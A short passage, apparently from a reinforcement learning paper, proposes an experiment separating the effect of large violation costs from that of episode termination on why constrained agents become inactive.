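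A researcher could isolate the effect of termination by training the same methods in four versions of one game, combining a small or large cost per violation with termination or no termination. Every version would use a cost limit of zero, and every trained policy would run in the same test without termination. If agents became inactive only when the cost was large, the penalty would be the cause, and if they did so only when episodes ended early, the cause would be termination.
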